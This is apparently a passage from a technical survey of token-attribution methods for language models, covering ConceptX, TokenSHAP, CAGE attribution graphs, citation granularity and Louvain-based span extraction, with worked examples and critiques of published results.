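| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| ConceptX, deletion | 0.281 | 0.247 |
| ConceptX, neutral replacement | 0.252 | 0.253 |
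| ConceptX, antonym replacement | 0.297 | 0.232 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked directly | 0.417 | 0.417 |

TokenSHAP won on Gemma and narrowly lost to two versions of ConceptX on Mistral. Amara and colleagues infer that Gemma relies more on function words such as "not" and "without", and concede that ConceptX can miss negation. However, a separate RoBERTa classifier measured the change in sentiment, so the test mainly shows whether the chosen word expressed sentiment. That would explain why GPT-4o mini did best even though it had no access to the inner workings of Gemma or Mistral.

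Replacing words in place also had no consistent benefit. In one test, ConceptX and TokenSHAP were used to find the word that made Mistral answer a harmful request, so that it could be deleted. Attacks succeeded 24.2% of the time when ConceptX computed its scores by deleting words and 28.1% when it used neutral replacements, compared with 31.2% for TokenSHAP and 46.3% with no defence.

### Enlarging the part of the output to explain

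The output can also be too fragmented. Suppose a model writes that a company earned one million and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013 respectively, and a user wants to know which source supports "one". The model writes from left to right, so when it produces "one" it has not yet produced "million dollars" or "in 2012", and its attention weights at that step may not point to the right evidence.

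*Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a dependency tree to enlarge the target. The method starts at "one", moves up to the nearest verb, "earned", and collects the words that depend on that verb directly or indirectly. It leaves out parallel items that belong to the other fact ("two million dollars" and "2013"). For each collected word, it takes the two source tokens with the highest attention weights, then combines these sets and adds up their scores.

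Ding and colleagues tested whether this identified the passage or sentence that human annotators had marked as evidence. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after they added the dependency tree. The methods based on hidden states, which are the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, search for source text with similar vectors.

| Method | Model | QuoteSum | VERI-GRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
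| Attention, evidence combined | Qwen2 7B | 79.4 → 93.3 | 70.9 → 84.6 |
| Attention, evidence combined | Llama2 7B | 81.3 → 94.0 | 66.7 → 78.2 |
| Hidden states, evidence combined | Qwen2 7B | 80.0 → 89.4 | 73.1 → 81.9 |
| Hidden states, evidence combined | Llama2 7B | 80.1 → 88.6 | 65.3 → 80.3 |
| Hidden states, averaged | Qwen2 7B | 80.4 → 79.3 | 67.1 → 62.8 |
| Hidden states, averaged | Llama2 7B | 77.1 → 72.2 | 64.5 → 60.7 |

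The larger target helped when the method found evidence for each word separately and then combined it. It hurt when the method first averaged all the words into one vector, probably because averaging blurred their individual meanings. Extending the target to the whole sentence also worked less well than following the tree.

Ding and colleagues then removed the chosen passage and measured how far the log probability of the target fell. On QuoteSum with Qwen2, it fell by 4.08 without the tree and 6.17 with it, close to the 6.41 for the best possible passage. But using Llama2's attention to explain Qwen2's answers gave a drop of 6.18. Since another model's attention worked equally well, the method may be matching similar text rather than tracing how Qwen2 produced its answer. Most answers in both datasets are copied word for word from a source, which makes text matching especially effective.

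With the larger target, most words in the same clause also share a target, so "one" and "company" receive nearly the same evidence. This suits a user who wants to check a fact, but not one who wants to know why the model chose a particular word.

### How large should a unit be?

Larger units take less computation to score and leave more of the text intact, while smaller units locate the influence more precisely. The best size probably depends on the task, but attribution studies provide little direct evidence on this.

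*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a related study from Johns Hopkins University, tested citations by four models with between 8 and 120 billion parameters. The models received long documents divided into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and cited blocks as they answered questions. Another language model judged whether the cited blocks supported each statement. The quality score, F1, combined precision (the share of cited blocks with relevant information) and recall (a rating of how fully the cited blocks together supported the statement).

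Citation quality was usually best with blocks of four to eight sentences, about a paragraph. Wang and colleagues compared only statements with similar amounts of cited text. Where Llama-3.3-70B cited between 8 and 15 sentences, F1 was 0.372 with single sentences and 0.667 with blocks of eight. The best block size also varied by task. Where the model cited 16 to 31 sentences, it was four for questions that combine several documents and 16 for summaries of government reports. Across all statements, moving from single sentences to the best block size for citations changed answer correctness only slightly, by −2.3% to +4.4% depending on the model.

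The precision measure favours large blocks, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, two of which are relevant and together fully support its statement. The citations have a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40 if each sentence is counted separately, but score 1 on both measures if the eight are counted as one block. Wang and colleagues reply that a model able to cite single sentences precisely would have cited only the two relevant ones.

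That reply does not account for how the statements were matched. When the model cites blocks of eight sentences, any statement with one citation falls into the range of 8 to 15 sentences. When it cites single sentences, a statement needs at least eight citations to reach that range, and the model may give that many mostly when the evidence is scattered or the model is uncertain. The two groups may therefore differ in difficulty. The precision problem affects recall less, and in the example that Wang and colleagues analysed most closely, recall was highest with blocks of eight sentences.

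The study measures the citations a model writes, not causal attribution. A model can cite a paragraph it did not use, and Wang and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the evidence shaped an answer or the model added it afterwards. A paragraph may be the best unit for a written citation even if the answer depended on a single word in it.

### Can refinement find a word hidden in a phrase?

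The main objection to dividing the text first is that a decisive word may end up inside an otherwise neutral phrase. The usual reply is that a method such as MExGen can split the phrase later and find the word, which works when the larger unit has a high score. If "Houston" determines the answer, removing its sentence changes the answer, so the sentence ranks highly and the next round can single out the word.

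However, it only works if the method goes on to score individual words. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for questions but stopped at phrases for summaries. In the summary explanations, a ten-word phrase with one influential word looks the same as a phrase in which all ten words contributed.

A decisive word can also be in a unit with a low score, which MExGen never opens. There are several ways for this to happen:

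- **Opposite effects cancel.** Take the review sentence "The acting is superb, although the plot is dull". If the first half raises the probability of a positive label by 0.30 and the second lowers it by 0.30, removing the whole sentence may change nothing.
- **The text repeats the information.** If two sentences mention Houston, removing either one leaves the answer intact, and both score near zero. C-LIME can detect this by removing both at once, but for the larger models Monteiro Paes and colleagues scored sentences only by removing them one at a time.
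- **The unit works against the output.** MExGen selects the highest scores, including their sign. A sentence that strongly discouraged the model's answer gets the lowest score and stays whole, although it may contain a very influential word.

Selecting units by the absolute value of their scores would solve the last problem but not the other two. The risk also grows when the method splits fewer units. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied MExGen to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and split only the top-ranked sentence of each SQuAD paragraph. That is reasonable when one sentence contains the answer, but when a question depends on two sentences, one of them would remain unsplit.

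Refinement therefore works well for locating influence within units that already stand out, but it is poor evidence that the other units contain nothing important. The published tests compare complete methods, so they do not show how often refinement misses an influential word. An analyst could measure this on a sample of texts by removing each word in turn and counting how many of the most influential words lie in units that MExGen left whole. A 400-word article would take 400 runs, which is too many for everyday use but practical for an occasional check. This check would catch words in the first and third situations, but detecting repeated information would require removing several words together.

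## How do attribution scores become a graph?

Attribution scores become a graph when an analyst treats each token as a node and each score as a weighted link from an earlier token to a later one. The analyst can then trace influence through text the model itself wrote, which matters when a model reasons before it answers.

The analyst first builds an attribution table. Each row covers one generated token and lists the score that an attribution method gives every earlier token. In the following example, the prompt is tokens A and B, the response is $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the scores in each row add up to 1.

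| Generated token | A | B | $y_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| $y_2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The token $y_1$ has a row because the model produced it, and a column because the model read it when producing $y_2$. Prompt tokens have only columns.

### What counts as a feature?

As in Nguyen's translation example, the most important token in the second row depends on which tokens can receive a score. Among the prompt tokens, B is three times as important as A, but $y_1$ is the most important token if it can receive a score too.

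Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for wrongly concluding from high scores on generated tokens that the prompt mattered little. For example, suppose a model's summary contains a fact that isn't in the source document, and most of the attribution for that fact falls on the preceding words of the summary. Something in the document may have led the model to write those words, but a practitioner might conclude that the document played no part and try to fix how the model generates text.

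Nguyen's remedy is to hold the generated words fixed and assign scores only to the document. In the table, this keeps the 0.1 and 0.3 in the second row and drops the 0.6. The resulting scores answer a clearer question, but still only part of the practitioner's, because they leave out any influence that A and B had on $y_2$ through $y_1$.

The omission grows as the reasoning gets longer. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied an attribution method to Qwen3-8B on a task of finding several facts in a long text. As the reasoning lengthened, the share of attribution that went to reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of key prompt tokens that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%.

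### CAGE, step by step

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced a method called CAGE that includes this indirect influence. It works as follows:

1. Choose an existing attribution method, which Walker and Ewetz call the base method, and use it to fill the attribution table $T$.
2. Replace every negative score with zero and divide each row by its total:

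$$W_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}.$$

3. Draw a link from token $j$ to token $i$ with weight $W_{ij}$. Links run only from earlier tokens to later generated ones, and the weights of the links into each generated token are non-negative and add up to 1.
4. For the token to be explained, multiply the weights along every path that leads back to a prompt token, then add up the paths.

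The third step produces a token graph. Walker and Ewetz call it an attribution graph, a name other researchers use for graphs that include a model's internal features. An analyst can hide links below a chosen weight when displaying the graph.

In the example, A can reach $y_2$ directly or through $y_1$:

| Prompt token | Direct | Through $y_1$ | Path total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.58 |
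| B | 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.42 |

B has the higher direct score, but A has the higher path total. The totals add up to 1 because CAGE passes all of $y_1$'s attribution back to the prompt.

Longer responses also have paths through several generated tokens. Suppose a third token $y_3$ draws 0.1 from B, 0.2 from $y_1$ and 0.7 from $y_2$. Its path total for A is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.58 = 0.566$, and its total for B is 0.434. The calculation has to use the path totals of $y_2$, not its direct scores. With direct scores, A would receive 0.23 and B 0.35, which reverses the ranking and loses the remaining 0.42. Walker and Ewetz's formula for a single token contains this error as printed, but their formula for the whole table is correct:

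$$Q = W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = W(I - W)^{-1}.$$

Here $Q$ contains the path totals, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $W$ has extra rows of zeros for the prompt tokens to make it square. $W^2$ covers paths with two links, $W^3$ paths with three, and so on. The series ends because every link moves forward in the text.

CAGE explains several output tokens together by adding up their rows of $Q$. The usual approach, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, adds up only the direct scores from the prompt. When the response has only one token or sentence, the two approaches give the same result.

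### From tokens to sentences

Walker and Ewetz ran their experiments on sentences to reduce computation. If the base method scores tokens, CAGE links two sentences by averaging all the scores from the tokens of one to the tokens of the other. For example, if two source tokens have scores of 0.4 and 0.2 for one generated token, and 0.1 and 0.1 for another, the sentence link is 0.2. The same calculation would work for phrases. Software sets the sentence boundaries in advance, whereas community detection looks for groups in the scores.

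Like the mean score of a long span, a block average can dilute a single strong link. Suppose a generated sentence has 10 tokens and two prompt sentences might have influenced it:

| Prompt sentence | Scores | Sum | Block average | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | One link of 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 / 200 = 0.0045 | 31% |
| 5 tokens | 50 links of 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 50 = 0.01 | 69% |

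The longer sentence has the only strong link and the larger sum, but the shorter one receives more than twice the share. If the strong link connects a number in the prompt to the same number in the answer, that link is the most useful fact in the table, and averaging obscures it. Reporting each block's largest score next to its average would reveal such links.

Averaging can also cancel influence. CAGE averages the raw scores before it replaces negative values with zero, so a sentence whose tokens score 0.5 and −0.5 gets a link of zero, even though both tokens had an effect. A base method can avoid this averaging by removing a whole sentence and measuring the effect, as Walker and Ewetz did for perturbation.

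### CAGE's results

Walker and Ewetz tested two versions of Llama 3 and two of Qwen 3 on three datasets. In Facts, the prompt contains nine claims, the response repeats three of them, and the explanation covers two of those three. Math has short arithmetic problems with added distractors that read "Unrelated sentence." MorehopQA has questions that require several facts and a further step, such as counting the letters in a name.

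The CAGE paper compares CAGE with row attribution for five base methods. Perturbation replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measures the fall in the log probability of the generated text. ReAGent replaces the sentence with another model's predictions instead. Context length probing also uses end-of-sequence tokens, but measures the change in the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The last two methods are integrated gradients (IG) and attention weights multiplied by IG scores.

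To test faithfulness, Walker and Ewetz deleted the prompt sentences in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the output's probability, a metric called RISE. A smaller area is better because it means the probability fell early. The table gives CAGE's percentage reduction in this area compared with row attribution, calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset and model | Perturbation | ReAGent | Context length probing | IG | Attention × IG |
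|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorehopQA, Llama 3 3B | 10 | 13 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| MorehopQA, Llama 3 8B | 10 | 11 | 4 | 13 | 11 |
| MorehopQA, Qwen 3 4B | 14 | 19 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| MorehopQA, Qwen 3 8B | 25 | 24 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Facts, Llama 3 3B | 13 | 11 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Facts, Llama 3 8B | 7 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Facts, Qwen 3 4B | 15 | 16 | 1 | 1 | under 1 |
| Facts, Qwen 3 8B | 23 | 23 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Math, Llama 3 3B | 26 | 28 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
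| Math, Llama 3 8B | 22 | 21 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Math, Qwen 3 4B | 23 | 25 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Math, Qwen 3 8B | 21 | 26 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

CAGE had the better average in all 60 comparisons, and in another 60 with MAS, a related metric that also measures how well the sizes of the scores match the falls in probability. But the smallest gains were negligible. With attention × IG on Facts and Qwen 3 4B, the area fell from 0.260 to 0.259, while the standard deviation across examples was 0.12.

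Gains were consistently large only for perturbation and ReAGent. For the other three methods, 28 of the 36 gains were below 10%. Block averaging can't be the only reason for these small gains, because context length probing scored whole sentences directly and also gained little. The choice of base method often mattered more than whether the graph was used. On MorehopQA with Llama 3 8B, context length probing had an area of 0.332 without CAGE, while IG had 0.412 with it.

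CAGE did not improve attribution coverage, a different measure, in three of the 20 tests. Attribution coverage is the share of important sentences in a Math problem that each receive between 50% and 150% of an equal share of the attribution. With four important sentences, an equal share is 25%, so a sentence counts if it receives between 12.5% and 37.5%.

| Test that CAGE lost | Row attribution | CAGE |
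|---|---|---|
| IG, Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| IG, Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Attention × IG, Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.399 |

CAGE won the other 17 tests, with average gains of 40% in coverage and between 11% and 16% in the deletion tests. Walker and Ewetz's abstract presents "up to 40%" as a gain in faithfulness, but coverage is higher when scores are spread evenly over the sentences that people consider relevant, regardless of which sentences the model used. Path totals may have an advantage on coverage because they mix the scores of many generated sentences, which tends to even them out.

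### Can deletion confirm a path?

Deletion tests also only partly check the central claim about paths. To measure the probability of the original response, the analyst removes part of the prompt, such as A, but gives the model the original $y_1$ when it predicts $y_2$. Any influence A had on $y_2$ by causing the model to write $y_1$ therefore remains after A is removed.

If the measured probability covers the whole response, removing A also makes $y_1$ less likely, so the test detects A's importance. But adding up the direct scores for every generated sentence, not just the explained ones, might work equally well and would be a useful baseline. If the probability covers only $y_2$, the test measures little beyond A's direct effect.

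A more direct check would be to remove A, let the model write a new response, and see whether its answer changes. Nguyen points out that regenerating the response measures something different from rescoring the original text. However, what it measures is close to what path totals are meant to measure.

### Have later methods been compared with CAGE?

Several papers from 2026 also trace influence through generated text. FlashTrace, by Pan and colleagues, works backwards in rounds. It first scores everything that influenced the answer, then uses the reasoning tokens' scores as weights for the next round. Pan and colleagues describe CAGE as concurrent work that is limited to sentences and too computationally demanding for long contexts.

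Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use almost the same sum over paths as CAGE for models that process images and text. Their method, VTRACE, multiplies each link by a factor $\gamma$, which controls the influence of longer paths:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \cdots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I.$$

VTRACE divides the whole table by its largest entry instead of rescaling each row. If $\gamma$ were 1 and the weights were the same, the result would be identical to CAGE's. In one example, the model's answer depended on an officer's cap in a picture. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct score, 51st by strongest single path, and second by the sum over all paths. Across six benchmarks, removing the indirect paths from VTRACE raised the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, from 0.187 to 0.273. This is the best evidence from another research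 group that summing paths helps, although the test scored the whole response, so the limitation described above applies.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores prompt tokens without a token graph. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with chosen prompt tokens masked, keeping the response fixed. It then traces the difference in the response's log probability back through the model's internal operations, dividing it into positive and negative scores for the masked tokens. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had a lower (better) area under the deletion curve than FlashTrace on MoreHopQA (0.070 vs. 0.128) and MATH (0.232 vs. 0.349). FlashTrace did better on retrieval tasks with several queries.

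Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues included CAGE in their comparisons. Their figures also can't be compared with Walker and Ewetz's, because both groups deleted tokens, while Walker and Ewetz deleted sentences. The MATH dataset that Liang and colleagues used is also different from the arithmetic problems in Walker and Ewetz's Math.

*Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same idea to long conversations, tracing each of the model's earlier turns back through its own context. On one dataset, TauBench, this recursion raised the share of correct source turns found from 18% to 87% with two attention-based methods. It also raised the share from 39.8% to 76.5% with a method that matched texts by meaning without using the model's internals. Recursion can therefore recover a conversation's structure without any evidence of what the model used, so finding the right sources doesn't by itself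 show that an attribution is faithful.

### Does influence multiply?

CAGE assumes that influence multiplies along a path. If A accounts for 80% of $y_1$, and $y_1$ accounts for 60% of $y_2$, then A accounts for 48% of $y_2$ through $y_1$. This holds only if $y_2$ depends equally on all the information that $y_1$ carries from the prompt.

A generated sentence often contains several pieces of information, and a later sentence may use only one of them. Suppose a model writes "Anna from Leeds has 12 apples", and 80% of the attribution goes to a prompt sentence about where Anna lives and 20% to one about her apples. The model then writes "Half of 12 is 6", which uses only the number, but the graph passes 80% of the weight of the link between the two generated sentences to the prompt sentence about Leeds. Changing "Leeds" to "York" would presumably leave the answer at 6. Smaller units reduce this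 problem, since a phrase such as "12 apples" would have its own node, but they require more computation.

Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction and don't claim it reproduces the model's computation. They defend the linear rule as common practice in interpretability research. This is a reason to treat path totals as a first estimate, which an analyst can check by editing the prompt.

### What clipping and rescaling lose

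CAGE replaces negative scores with zero, so the explanation doesn't show which tokens made an output less likely. If the raw scores for $y_2$ are 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for $y_1$, the row becomes 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Adding a third prompt token C with a raw score of −1.5 would leave those weights unchanged and give C a weight of zero, although C had the largest effect. Replacing negative scores with zero also removes indirect support. If C made $y_1$ less likely and $y_1$ made $y_2$ less likely, the two negative links would multiply to a positive one, but CAGE sets both to zero.

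Rescaling removes the scores' absolute size. Raw scores of 0.002, 0.006 and 0.012 also become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A generated token whose scores are close to zero, and perhaps mostly noise, therefore passes on as much weight as one with strong links to the earlier text.

Walker and Ewetz argue that both steps are necessary. Without rescaling, path totals can grow until one sentence dominates the rest. Negative scores can flip signs repeatedly or cancel each other along the paths. They tested this on 100 MorehopQA examples. The table gives areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

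| Model and base method | Row attribution | CAGE | Clipped but not rescaled | Neither step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, perturbation | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention × IG | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |
| Qwen 3 14B, perturbation | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |

Rescaling clearly helped with perturbation. On the 14B model, CAGE without rescaling did slightly worse than row attribution. With attention × IG, however, CAGE did slightly better without rescaling, which contradicts Walker and Ewetz's statement that relaxing either condition consistently worsens the results.

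The evidence for clipping is weaker. Without rescaling, keeping or dropping the negative scores made little difference. The experiment also did not test the most informative alternative, which is to keep the signs and divide each row by the sum of its absolute values. The absolute weights into each token would then sum to 1, so path totals could not grow without limit. Positive and negative paths could still cancel, but that would sometimes be correct, because a prompt token can support an answer by one route and oppose it by another. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately would show both effects.

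## How does community detection find phrases in the graph?

CAGE uses a token graph to trace influence back to the prompt. The same kind of graph can also indicate which tokens belong together. Community detection searches for groups of tokens that are linked to each other more strongly than chance would predict. Ray Choudhury and colleagues used this approach to extract span pairs from classifiers.

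### Modularity

The usual measure of a division into communities is its modularity, which compares the weight of the links inside communities with the weight expected by chance. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, give the formula for a graph with weighted links:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{c_i = c_j}\Bigl(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\Bigr).$$

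$A_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of links to node $i$, $m$ is the total weight of links in the graph, and $c_i$ is the community of node $i$. The sum covers all pairs of nodes in the same community ($c_i = c_j$), counting each pair in both orders and including each node paired with itself.

Under the chance model, the expected weight of the link between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $k_i k_j / 2m$. The model assumes that each token's total link weight stays the same but is distributed at random. Two tokens with many strong links are therefore expected to have a fairly strong link to each other, and only the weight above that expected value counts as evidence that they belong together.

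For calculations by hand, it is easier to add up the communities one at a time:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{W_c}{m} - \left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right],$$

where $W_c$ is the weight of the links inside community $c$ and $K_c$ is the sum of $k_i$ over its nodes. Putting the whole graph into one community gives a modularity of exactly 0, so a useful division has to score higher than that.

### The Louvain algorithm

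Checking every possible division is feasible only for tiny graphs. Eight tokens can form communities in 4,140 ways, and thirty tokens in more than $10^{23}$. Blondel and colleagues' algorithm, which takes its name from the university town of Louvain-la-Neuve, finds a good division quickly by repeating two phases:

1. **Moving nodes.** Every node starts in its own community. The algorithm takes the nodes in turn and moves each one to the neighbouring community that raises modularity most, or leaves it in place if no move would raise it. It goes through the nodes repeatedly until no single move helps.
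2. **Merging communities.** Each community becomes one node in a new, smaller graph. The link between two new nodes is the sum of the links between their members. The algorithm then returns to moving nodes.

It stops when neither phase changes anything. Each move is cheap to evaluate, because adding an isolated node $i$ to community $C$ changes modularity by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{w_{iC}}{m} - \frac{k_i K_C}{2m^2},$$

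where $w_{iC}$ is the total weight of the links between $i$ and $C$. This is positive when $w_{iC}$ is greater than $k_i K_C / 2m$, the weight that the chance model predicts. The same comparison decides whether two whole communities should merge.

### Word pairs or phrase pairs?

In this example, the premise is "Two women are running", the hypothesis is "Two men are walking", and links run only between the two sentences. The noun phrases "Two women" and "Two men" form one block of four tokens, and the verb phrases "are running" and "are walking" form another. The table gives two invented sets of link weights. The links between blocks are weak and identical in both sets, but the links within blocks differ.

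| | Uneven weights | Even weights |
|---|---|---|
| "Two"–"Two" and "are"–"are" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "women"–"men" and "running"–"walking" | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Each of the four other links inside a block | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Each of the eight links between blocks | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total weight, $m$ | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Modularity of four word pairs | **0.410** | 0.212 |
| Modularity of two phrase pairs | 0.333 | **0.346** |

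With uneven weights, the two phrase pairs contain 2.0 of the 2.4 total weight. Each has half the total node weight, so modularity is $2.0/2.4 - 2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.333$. The four word pairs contain less weight, 1.6, but the chance model also predicts much less for such small groups, so modularity rises to 0.410. With even weights, the phrase pairs have higher modularity than the word pairs.

In both cases, the Louvain algorithm first pairs similar words: "Two" with "Two", "women" with "men", and so on. It then checks whether to merge the first two pairs. Under the uneven weights, the links between them add up to 0.20, below the 0.29 expected by chance, so the algorithm stops at word pairs. Under the even weights, the links add up to 0.50, above the 0.325 expected by chance, so the algorithm merges the pairs, grouping "Two women" with "Two men".

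The sentences and their grammar are identical in the two cases, so the scores determine whether the output consists of words or phrases. The graph has no link between "Two" and "women" because both are in the premise, so they are grouped only if both have strong links to the same words in the hypothesis. A span found this way is evidence of those shared links, but not that the model combined the words into a phrase.

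### From attention weights to span pairs

Ray Choudhury and colleagues apply the algorithm to fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa classifiers in five steps:

1. Choose one attention head from the top layer.
2. Build a bipartite graph, which has two sets of nodes and links only between the sets. Here the sets are the tokens of the two input parts, and the head's attention weights supply the links.
3. Run the Louvain algorithm to find communities.
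4. Within each community, join neighbouring tokens from the same part into spans.
5. Pair the spans from one part with those from the other, score each pair by adding up the weights of the links between its spans, and rank the pairs.

Suppose a community contains "Two", "women" and "running" from the premise, and "men" and "walking" from the hypothesis. "Two" and "women" become one span, but "running" stays separate because "are" is missing. With the uneven weights, the four possible pairs rank as follows:

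| Span pair | Sum of link weights |
|---|---|
| "Two women" + "men" | 0.60 |
| "running" + "walking" | 0.50 |
| "Two women" + "walking" | 0.10 |
| "running" + "men" | 0.05 |

The method does not use word order until the fourth step. Modularity depends only on the links in the graph, so one function word in a different community is enough to split a phrase.

Attention gives each pair of tokens two weights, since "women" can attend to "men" and "men" to "women". The worked example uses one weight per pair for simplicity. Ray Choudhury and colleagues keep both weights and use a version of modularity for directed graphs, in which the chance model multiplies one token's total outgoing weight by the other's total incoming weight.

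### Choosing the attention head

Ray Choudhury and colleagues chose the most important head instead of averaging the heads, because different heads capture different relations between words. They made this choice in two ways, both of which start from the summary vector. This is the list of numbers that the top layer produces for a special token at the start of the input, and the classifier uses it to calculate its label. They treat this vector as a series of slices, one for each head.

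For each slice, the "classifier weight" method takes the weights that connect it to the predicted label, adds those where the slice's numbers are positive, and subtracts those where they are negative. It then picks the head with the highest total. This ignores how large the slice's numbers are. Suppose one slice is (2, −0.1) with weights (0.3, 0.4), and another is (0.1, 0.1) with weights (0.5, 0.5). The first adds 0.56 to the label's score and the second adds only 0.10, but the method picks the second because its total is 1.0 and the first's is −0.1.

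The "scalar mix" method freezes the model and trains a new classifier on a weighted mixture of the slices. The head whose slice gets the largest weight is the most important. Since these weights are learned once for the whole model, the method selects the same head for every input, whereas the classifier-weight method can select a different head for each input.

Both methods assume that each slice belongs to one head. In a standard BERT layer, however, another matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads before they reach the summary vector, so each slice corresponds only loosely to one head.

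Using the top layer causes a larger problem. Ray Choudhury and colleagues chose it because its attention determines the final representation that the classifier reads. But that representation is the summary vector, which depends on the special token's own attention weights. The top-layer weights between "women" and "men" affect only the final vectors of those two words, which the classifier does not use. Setting every top-layer link between the two sentences' words to zero would therefore leave the label unchanged. The links may still resemble comparisons the model made in earlier layers, but the method does not guarantee this.

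Ray Choudhury and colleagues note that any method that scores token pairs, not only attention, could supply the links for grouping. Sun and colleagues later also used Shapley values and a method based on integrated gradients.

### How well did the extracted pairs do?

Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested the top one, three and five span pairs against the Part Phrase and Random Phrase baselines from their study of human annotations. They published the scores as charts and discuss the results for the top three pairs:

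| Test | Result compared with the baselines |
|---|---|
| Post-hoc accuracy | Clearly better |
| Sufficiency | Slightly better |
| Comprehensiveness | Much worse |

Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the explanations are often sufficient but not always comprehensive, and describe the method as having had "modest success".

An explanation can be sufficient but not comprehensive if the input contains several reasons for the label. In one SNLI example, the premise describes "One tan girl" running and leaning over an object, and the hypothesis is "A boy runs into a wall". The top span pair is "One tan girl" and "a boy". These spans alone suggest a contradiction, but the rest of the text might still suggest one without them.

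That does not explain why random spans should do better on comprehensiveness. Length may be part of the reason. The spans in the seven top-ranked pairs that Ray Choudhury and colleagues print average 1.4 words, while the baselines took their span lengths from the human annotations, where high-level spans were much longer. It is unclear whether the researchers divided these scores by the number of tokens, as they had for the human spans. If they did not, the baselines probably removed more text, which makes their higher comprehensiveness less impressive and the extracted spans' higher post-hoc accuracy more impressive. If they did, short spans should have had an advantage on comprehensiveness, which makes the extracted spans' lower score harder to excuse.

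The weakness may also come from the grouping. Sun and colleagues, whose span pairs also did poorly on comprehensiveness, suggest that the Louvain algorithm may be a limiting factor.

In the printed examples of the output, the last column shows whether Ray Choudhury and colleagues judged the two spans to have a relation that fits the label.

| Top span pair | Premise in brief | Hypothesis in brief | Judgement |
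|---|---|---|---|
| "A couple" + "married" | Two people walk "hand in hand" | They are married | Correct |
| "hand" + "together" | Same premise | They are walking together | Incorrect |
| "ocean waves" + "beach" | A family enjoys "feeling ocean waves" | The family is at the beach | Correct |
| "feeling" + "is" | Same premise | The family is at a restaurant | Incorrect |

They judged four of the seven examples correct. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a classifier could in principle have relied on "feeling" and "is". The pair "hand" and "together" also seems more incomplete than wrong, because walking "hand in hand" implies walking together, but the span contains only one word of the expression.

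Ray Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the method also does not produce the two levels of span, high and low, that their SpanEx annotators marked. The Louvain algorithm might supply both levels, because its passes form a hierarchy. With the even weights above, the first pass groups "women" with "men" and the second groups "Two women" with "Two men", so an analyst could keep both groupings. With the uneven weights, the algorithm finds only the word pairs.

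### Phrase boundaries depend on the rest of the text

Modularity has a resolution limit, so it can miss communities that are small compared with the whole graph. Blondel and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of 30 cliques. Each clique has five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single link joins it to the next clique. The cliques are the obvious communities and give a modularity of 0.876, but merging them into 15 neighbouring pairs raises modularity to 0.888. The Louvain algorithm finds the 30 cliques in its first pass and merges them in its second. Blondel and colleagues argue that keeping the intermediate results largely avoids the problem.

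This happens because the chance model depends on the total weight $m$. As the graph grows, the expected weight between any two groups falls, so weaker links are enough to merge them. Even in a small graph of two short sentences, this makes the phrases depend on unrelated text.

In the example with uneven weights, "Two"–"Two" and "women"–"men" stayed apart because the links between them totalled 0.20, less than the 0.29 expected by chance. Now suppose each sentence gains another clause, which doubles the total weight but has no links to the original words and leaves their scores unchanged. The expected weight falls to 0.15, so the pairs merge into "Two women" and "Two men". If the added clauses more than triple the total weight, modularity also favours merging the noun phrases with the verb phrases, and the spans become whole clauses.

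This could be especially problematic in fact-checking, where evidence passages vary in length. The same claim and decisive words might produce short spans with one passage and long spans with another. A common remedy is to multiply the chance term by a resolution setting, where higher values give smaller communities. But someone has to choose the value, and one that suits short passages may not suit long ones.

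### Communities in random scores

The algorithm will usually find communities even if the scores are noise, because it searches for the best division among thousands or more. Even in a table of random numbers, some division will almost always score higher than the chance model predicts.

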